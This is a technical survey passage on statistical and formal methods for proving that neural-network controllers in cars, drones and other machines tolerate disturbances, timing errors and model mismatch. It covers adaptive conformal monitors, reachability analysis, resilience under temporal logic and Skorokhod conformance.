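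Lin and colleagues estimated distances above 0.1 in all their tests, including those under unchanged conditions, so the method could not guarantee 90% coverage for either car. Some of that distance may be estimation noise, since even two small samples from the same distribution differ. They report that the robust bound covered only 41% of cases for the F1Tenth car under unchanged conditions, compared with 92% for the plain bound. This comparison probably contains an error and should not count against the method, because a robust bound is by construction at least as wide as the plain one and so cannot cover fewer cases on the same data.

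If the assessor knows what has changed, reweighting the calibration runs may be enough. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this when learning STL formulas from data, by estimating how much more or less likely each kind of trajectory is in service than in calibration. If rain accounts for 10% of the calibration runs but 30% of service, each rainy run gets three times its normal weight. Reweighting cannot account for conditions that never occurred during calibration, such as snow.

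### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. The monitor compares each forecast with what then happened and adjusts the failure probability δₜ that it uses for the next bound:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here γ is a step size chosen by the user, not the correction above, and eₜ is 1 if the last bound was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A wrong bound lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next bound wider, and a correct one raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one bound in ten is wrong.

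Wider bounds cause more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues trained additional predictors on the runs with large errors and had the monitor select among them. For each monitor, the table shows the share of violations it warned of, followed by the share of its warnings that were correct.

| Monitor | F1Tenth car, five rays missing | Race car, up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | 56%; 85% | 90%; 67% |
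| Adaptive | 56%; 92% | 97%; 54% |
| Adaptive with additional predictors | 94%; 76% | 98%; 59% |

For the car with missing rays, the improvement came from the new predictors, and adapting the bound did not catch more violations. Training these predictors requires first collecting runs under the changed conditions. Lin and colleagues also gave the monitor the car's exact position at every step, so the results do not show how it would perform if its readings were late or wrong.

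The adaptive guarantee applies only to the long-run average. With these settings, the share of wrong bounds over T steps can be as high as 0.1 + 21/T, which is 10.2% over 10,000 steps but 20.5% over 200, the maximum length of an F1Tenth run. The wrong bounds are also likely to cluster just after conditions change, before the monitor adjusts, and a car could crash during that period, before it has run long enough for the guarantee to help.

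## Proving tolerance for all runs and carrying the proof to the real system

Even after 299 runs without a failure, the controller could still fail in one run in a hundred. A proof can rule out failure in every run that its assumptions allow, including combinations of starting state, noise and delay that nobody has tested. It requires a model of the physical system, limits on the starting states and errors, and a way to bound every output the neural network can produce over a range of inputs. If the physical system behaves differently from the model or exceeds the limits, the proof no longer applies.

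### Enclosing every run of a small loop

Reachability analysis computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. The earlier example loop can illustrate this, with a correction factor of 0.38, readings one step old, and the requirement that |x| be at most 1 from step 5 on. This time x can start anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5, and it keeps that value up to step 0. A neural network with two neurons computes the correction. The neurons turn the reading y into p = max(0, y) and q = max(0, −y), and the network outputs −0.38p + 0.38q, which equals −0.38y.

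With late readings, the current x is not enough to determine the next one. The model therefore stores the previous value as a second state variable, m:

x(t+1) = x(t) + network(m(t))  and  m(t+1) = x(t)

A delay of d steps takes d stored values for each delayed quantity. The simplest form of the analysis uses intervals:

1. Start with the allowed range for x and m, here 9.5 to 10.5 for both.
2. Enclose the network's output. For readings from 9.5 to 10.5, p has the same range and q is 0, so the output is between −3.99 and −3.61.
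3. Apply the model. The next x is at least 9.5 − 3.99 = 5.51 and at most 10.5 − 3.61 = 6.89. The old range of x becomes the new range of m.
4. Check the requirement on the new range, and repeat from item 2.

| Step | True range of x | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.89 to 6.51 | 5.51 to 6.89 |
| 2 | 2.28 to 2.52 | 1.52 to 3.28 |
| 3 | 0.04 to 0.05 | −1.10 to 1.19 |
| 4 | −0.91 to −0.82 | −2.34 to 0.61 |
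| 5 | −0.93 to −0.84 | −2.80 to 1.03 |

Every run meets the requirement at step 5, but the enclosure is too wide to prove it. The lower limit of 5.51 at step 1 combines an x of 9.5 with a stored value of 10.5, although the two are equal in any real run. The intervals do not preserve this equality, and the error builds up from step to step.

Better methods keep the connection by expressing each quantity as a formula in the starting value. Here x(1) = 0.62·x(0) and x(5) = −0.0885·x(0), which gives the true ranges and proves the requirement at step 5. This is easy because at each step the reading has the same sign for all starting values, so the same neuron is active in every run. If a reading y could range from −1 to 3, the first neuron would be active in some runs and not in others. A common remedy bounds the neuron's output p from above by the straight line from 0 at y = −1 to 3 at y = 3.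 At y = 0 the line is at 0.75 but p is 0, so the enclosure widens again. Splitting the range at zero removes this error but doubles the work. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables produces 4,096 pieces.

Some of the growth comes from the bounds on the physics. *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction* (Akella and Ames, 2021) proves that a disturbance of size at most δ moves a trajectory by at most δ·t·e^(Lt) after time t, where L limits how strongly the system's rate of change depends on its state. With δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is about 74 after 5 seconds. For a system that steadily returns to zero, such as ẋ = −x, the true deviation never exceeds 0.1. The bound is so loose because it must also hold for ẋ = x, which has the same L but moves away from zero.

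Value errors widen the range of readings in item 2. The example loop's exact limits on reading error are about 0.042 without delay and 0.065 with one step of delay. With two steps of delay the loop fails even if the readings are exact, so for constant delays its trade-off curve is the single point (0.042, 1). Each successful proof gives a point on or below the controller's curve, and each violation found by a search gives a point above it.

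### Delays that vary and updates that go missing

If each reading in the loop can be either on time or one step old, the program can track a separate set for each sequence of delays. At step 5 there are 16 sequences, and their sets together bound x between −0.93 and 0.96, so the requirement still holds at that step. By step 20 there are 524,288 sequences. Merging the sets at every step avoids this growth but gives looser enclosures.

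The same calculation covers some missed updates. If the controller skips an update, the actuator usually repeats its last command. When all other readings are on time, one skipped update affects this loop in the same way as a reading that is one step old. The 16 sequences therefore include every pattern of missed updates after step 0 in which no two are consecutive. Covering longer gaps requires more stored values.

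### What current tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents an annual comparison of programs that verify neural controllers in closed loop. This edition included four programs and 12 benchmarks. The table shows some results for one of the programs, CORA.

| Benchmark | State variables | Network layers | Time covered | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
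| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | proved | 33.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | proved | 411.6 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | undecided | 95.0 s |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor but not the 4-variable docking task, where simulated runs looked stable while the enclosure "explodes over time". Training also affects difficulty. On the navigation task, verification took 180 times as long for a standard controller, which required repeated splitting, as for one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Engineers who plan to verify a controller should therefore consider the training method's effect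 on verification time.

CORA proved 14 of the 23 problems in the 12 benchmarks, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs, for a cart and pole, covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as intended. All the controllers receive a short list of state values, not camera images. For a car that relies on a learned detector, the assessor would have to assume a limit on the detector's errors, and the proof would not cover objects the detector misses.

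Most programs work forwards from the starting states, because it is hard to compute which inputs to a neural network could have produced a given output. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with new methods for working backwards.

The competition's requirements are simple for STL: stay in a region, avoid one, or reach one by a deadline. Richer formulas can also be checked on enclosures, but a predicate is undecided when only part of an enclosure satisfies it. This makes "eventually" hard to check. If some runs bring a drone over its landing pad only at step 4 and others only at step 6, every run succeeds, but the predicate is undecided at both steps because neither enclosure lies wholly over the pad. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites a 2024 method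 that uses a four-valued version of STL to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. It also cites a fully automatic method for linear systems, which would not apply to most neural controllers because they are nonlinear.

Timing errors receive less attention. The competition's benchmarks fix the interval between control updates, so none of them tests late or missed updates. One of the four programs, immrax, doesn't model the interval and treats the controller as if it reacted continuously. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) lets the user analyse the same controller at different update frequencies, but each frequency is fixed. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) aims for safety certificates that do not depend on the delay. An assessor can also add stored readings to a model by hand, but this makes the model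 larger. If all 12 quadrotor variables could be up to three updates late, the model would need 48 variables instead of 12.

### Resilience

All the analyses above start from given error limits. Resilience reverses the question and asks for the largest disturbance that the system can withstand. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, consider a system

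x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k)

and define its resilience as the largest ε for which every trajectory meets the requirement when no component of d(k) exceeds ε in size at any step. If the undisturbed trajectory already violates the requirement, the resilience is 0.

This differs from the spatial robustness of a recording because the disturbance enters the dynamics and affects all later states. Without delay, the loop with the factor 0.38 follows x(k+1) = 0.62·x(k) + d(k). Starting from 10, the undisturbed x is 0.916 at step 5, so the recording tolerates value errors of up to 0.084. But five disturbances of size ε can shift x by up to 2.39ε by then, so the resilience is only 0.035. Akella and Ames describe a simulated robot that reaches a goal of radius 0.1 with a margin of 0.09, close to the maximum possible, but misses the goal when a disturbance is added.

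Saoud and colleagues prove that resilience behaves like a trajectory's tolerance. When a specification joins two parts with "and", its resilience is the smaller of the two parts' values, and when it joins them with "or", its resilience is at least the larger.

A resilience value can also cover some sensor errors. In the example loop, a reading error of e changes the correction by 0.38e, so a resilience of 0.035 covers reading errors up to 0.092. The resilience value is of little use for delay. A reading one step old is at first wrong by 3.8, which changes the correction by 1.44, about 40 times the resilience. The loop still tolerates this delay because the late reading is a value that x had one step earlier, not an arbitrary error.

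### Three ways of computing resilience

Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for the controller and its resilience together. For a linear system with a linear controller and a requirement that sets a flat-sided region for each step, they convert the problem into an equivalent one without disturbances. In their example, a robot had to be in one region at step 2 and in another from steps 4 to 6, and the best controller found tolerated disturbances of 0.0686 per step. The equivalent problem is still hard to optimise, so a solver may miss the best controller, but the bound for the controller it returns is valid.

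For nonlinear systems, they draw random sequences of disturbances, called scenarios, and choose the controller that withstands the largest disturbance in all of them. They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a given distance and speed behind another car at step 3, and a second distance and speed at step 4.

| Scenarios | Disturbance tolerated | Violation probability, at most (99% confidence) |
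|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

More scenarios lower the tolerated disturbance because they include more bad cases. These bounds apply to new sequences drawn in the same way, not to the worst sequence. In the example loop, the worst case requires all five disturbances to be near their limit in the same direction. If they are drawn uniformly, the chance that all five come within 10% of that limit is about 3 in 10 million, so 500 scenarios would almost certainly miss such a sequence. An assessor who expects random noise may accept these bounds, but one who worries about a steady push in one direction, such as from a crosswind or a miscalibrated sensor, needs a deterministic bound.

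Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, compute a lower bound for STL requirements in continuous time. They first calculate how far disturbances of a given size can move a linear system from its undisturbed path. Then they compute the STL margin for a sample of shifted paths and cover the paths in between by limiting how fast the margin can change, so the bound is deterministic even though it uses samples. For a motor that had to stay within safe limits for 20 seconds, the method gave 0.2089, compared with 0.0000000002 from an older way of bounding the paths. For two vehicles at a crossroads, it allowed a speed disturbance of 2.09 metres per second, and the vehicles collided in a simulation with a disturbance of 3 metres per second.

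The method checks only paths with a constant disturbance level. This is enough for a requirement that a condition always hold, because every position the system could reach at any moment lies on one of these paths. It may not be enough for requirements that use "or" or "eventually". Suppose x must be within 0.5 of zero at second 1 or at second 2. The undisturbed path is at −0.5 and then at 0.5, and disturbances can move it up or down by up to 1. Every constant shift meets the requirement, at second 1 if the shift is upward and at second 2 if it is downward. But a path pushed down by 1 at second 1 and up by 1 at second 2 is at −1.5 and then at 1.5, so it fails. The paper's result of 0.0187 for a motor that must eventually reach a target therefore needs a further check. For nonlinear systems, the method works only near an equilibrium point.

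In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) start from a finished controller. The designers of a symbolic controller divide the state space into cells, and an algorithm builds a table of the control inputs allowed in each cell. For each cell and input, they compute how far a disturbance can push the next state without taking it out of the set from which the controller can still succeed. An earlier, much stricter margin allowed the next state to land only in cells it could reach without the disturbance. In a test with a simple moving mass, the largest margin over all cells was 6 to 54 times the earlier one, depending on the grid. The margin was still 0 in some cells, so the largest value does not describe the whole system.

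These guarantees are deterministic, have no time limit, and cover nonlinear systems. The difficulty is the size of the table. A wheeled robot with three state variables needed 720,000 cells, and the computation took about five and a half minutes on a 56-core processor. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 12 variables into ten intervals would give a trillion cells.

| | Maximally resilient controllers, 2025 | Continuous-time method, 2026 | Symbolic margins, 2026 |
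|---|---|---|---|
| Time | discrete | continuous | discrete |
| Requirements | over a fixed number of steps | STL | stay in a set, reach it, end up staying there, or keep returning |
| Controller | linear or polynomial, designed by the method | none separate from the system | table of cells |
| Guarantee | deterministic for linear systems, with stated confidence for others | deterministic for "always" with linear systems, local for others | deterministic |
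| Tested on neural controllers | no | no | no |
| Covers timing errors | no | no | no |

All three methods could in principle handle constant delays by including stored readings in their models. A linear system remains linear with these readings added, so the 2025 method would mainly have to handle more variables. For a symbolic controller, storing one earlier state squares the number of cells, which for the moving mass would rise from 12,800 to about 164 million.

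### From the model to the machine

All these proofs concern a model, and the real machine will differ from it. Engineers can carry a proof over to the machine by treating this difference as a disturbance. If they can show that the machine's next state never differs from the model's prediction by more than the resilience, the proof covers the machine too. But a small timing difference can count as a large disturbance. If a valve opens at second 5 in the model and at second 5.2 on the machine, the two differ by the valve's full travel for 0.2 seconds.

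Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, compare whole trajectories in a way that allows for this. Conformance here means how closely two systems behave when they receive the same inputs. The comparison uses a retiming r, a continuous and strictly increasing function that matches each moment t on one trajectory to a moment r(t) on the other. It can stretch or compress time but cannot change the order of events. The Skorokhod distance between trajectories x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

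max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

The first term is the time distortion and the second is the value difference that remains after retiming. For the valve, the distance is at most 0.2 with time measured in seconds. Because one number covers both terms, the user has to decide what time distortion is equivalent to a given value difference. For an aircraft's pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues treated 0.5 seconds as equivalent to 0.08 radians.

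### How much to relax the requirement

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if two trajectories are less than δ apart and one meets a requirement, the other meets a relaxed version of it. In the relaxed version, a time window from a to b becomes a − 2δ to b + 2δ, because the window limits the time between two events, each of which can shift by δ. Each predicate loosens by the most its function can change when every variable changes by δ.

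Suppose two cars meet this requirement in the model: whenever the front car's speed is below 15 metres per second, the gap is at least 12 metres at some moment between 2 and 5 seconds later. The machine's trajectory is less than 0.5 from the model's, counting one second, one metre and one metre per second as equal. The relaxed requirement changes as follows:

- The window becomes 1 to 6 seconds.
- The gap must be at least 11 metres, because each car's position can differ by 0.5 metres.
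- The rule applies only when the front car's speed is below 14.5 metres per second.

The last change makes the condition of an "if … then" rule stricter because relaxing the rule means applying it in fewer situations. An example in the paper loosens the condition instead, which doesn't follow from the paper's definition.

An assessor usually wants the machine to meet the original requirement, and can ensure this by proving a tighter one for the model. Here, whenever the speed is below 15.5 metres per second, the model would need a gap of at least 13 metres at some moment between 3 and 4 seconds later. If the original window were shorter than 2 seconds, no window would remain after tightening, and the assessor would need a more accurate model.

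### Measuring the distance

To compare two systems, Deshmukh and colleagues searched for the input that drives their trajectories furthest apart. The method needs only runs of the two systems, so it also works when one of them contains a neural network. As in falsification, the largest distance found is only a lower bound on the largest that exists. Computing the distance between two trajectories of 2,001 points took 0.8 to 3.8 seconds, depending on how far apart in time the program looked for matches.

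In one test, they compared a pitch controller that acts continuously with a digital version that has a sensor delay and updates at fixed intervals. A distance of 1 corresponds to 0.5 seconds or 0.08 radians.

| Update interval | Largest distance found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.012 |
| 0.05 s | 0.049 |
| 0.1 s | 0.11 |
| 0.3 s | 0.39 |
| 0.5 s | 1.51 |

At 0.1 seconds, the distance of 0.11 amounts to 0.055 seconds or 0.0088 radians. If this distance were a true upper bound, a proof for the continuous controller would carry over to the digital one with time windows extended by 0.11 seconds at each end. A proof from immrax would need this kind of link before it applied to a real computer. At 0.5 seconds, the distance is too large for the proof to be very useful.

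Small differences between models can matter too. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two versions of an engine model that differed only in the controller's numerical integration method. After 296 simulations, their search found an input that drove the two versions 1.04 apart, just above the limit of 1 they had set.

For a real machine, the assessor can record runs, feed the same inputs to the model and compute the distance between each recorded run and the model's run. If the distance stays below δ in all of 299 independent runs from normal service, then with 95% confidence it stays below δ in at least 99% of such runs. The proof covers every run of the model, but its transfer to the machine has only this weaker, statistical assurance.

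### Sensors that drift apart

A retiming moves all components of a trajectory together, so it can represent a clock that runs fast but not separate delays in different sensors. Suppose the machine's log shows the rear car one step early and the front car one step late, and each car travels 2 metres per step. Any retiming that corrects one car makes the other worse. The best choice is to leave the timing unchanged and accept a value difference of 2 metres for each car.

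The relaxed requirement is still valid, but it treats a timing error as a value error that grows with speed. Comparing only the true motions of the model and the machine would show the clock errors only through the controller's reactions to them. To cover sensors whose clocks drift apart, the assessor has to give each sensor its own delay in the model and prove the requirement there. Conformance then has to account only for the remaining differences.
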